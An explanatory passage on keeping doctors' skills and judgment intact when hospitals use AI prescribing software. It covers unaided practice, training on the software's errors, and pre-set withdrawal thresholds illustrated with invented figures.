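Unaided practice is the most direct protection against losing skill. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar suggestion, to remove access to AI periodically. A hospital could have doctors handle a random 5 percent of low-risk cases without the software, which would also show whether their unaided performance was falling. Where the software prevents serious harm, withholding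 it from patients would be hard to justify, so doctors should practise on past cases instead.

Training should cover the system's failures as well as its controls. Guidance from the University of York recommends teaching the limitations of AI together with core clinical skills. Examples are more useful than a general warning. Doctors could work through ten real cases in which the software was wrong, mixed with others in which it was right, and learn after each one which fact should have changed their decision. If every case contained an error, they would mainly learn to reject the software's advice.

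A hospital should also decide before launch what would make it withdraw the system, because managers who have paid for software will find reasons to keep it. *From model failure to system harm* argues that no universal limits exist, since acceptable error and alert rates depend on staffing, the patients' risks and the alternatives. Each site has to set its own limits in advance and test them. For prescribing software, they might look like this, again with invented figures:

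| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| The advice contributes to serious harm | Suspend that type of alert the same day and investigate |
| Doctors accept at least 40 percent of wrong alerts two months in a row | Stop recommending drugs, show only the facts, and repeat the test |
| Doctors' unaided accuracy falls 5 points below its level before launch | Increase unaided practice, and withdraw the software if accuracy does not recover |
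| The supplier changes the model | Return to shadow mode until the tests are complete |

Such limits can give false alarms. If doctors really accept 24 percent of wrong alerts and a reviewer examines 20 wrong alerts a month, the reviewer will find an acceptance rate of 40 percent or more about one month in twelve by chance alone. Requiring two such months in a row makes false alarms very rare, but delays the response to a real problem by a month. A single case of serious harm should be enough to trigger a response.

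Somebody on duty needs the authority to switch the system off without calling a meeting. The hospital may have shortened appointments or cut posts assuming the system would always be available, so it also needs a way of working without the system, including enough staff.
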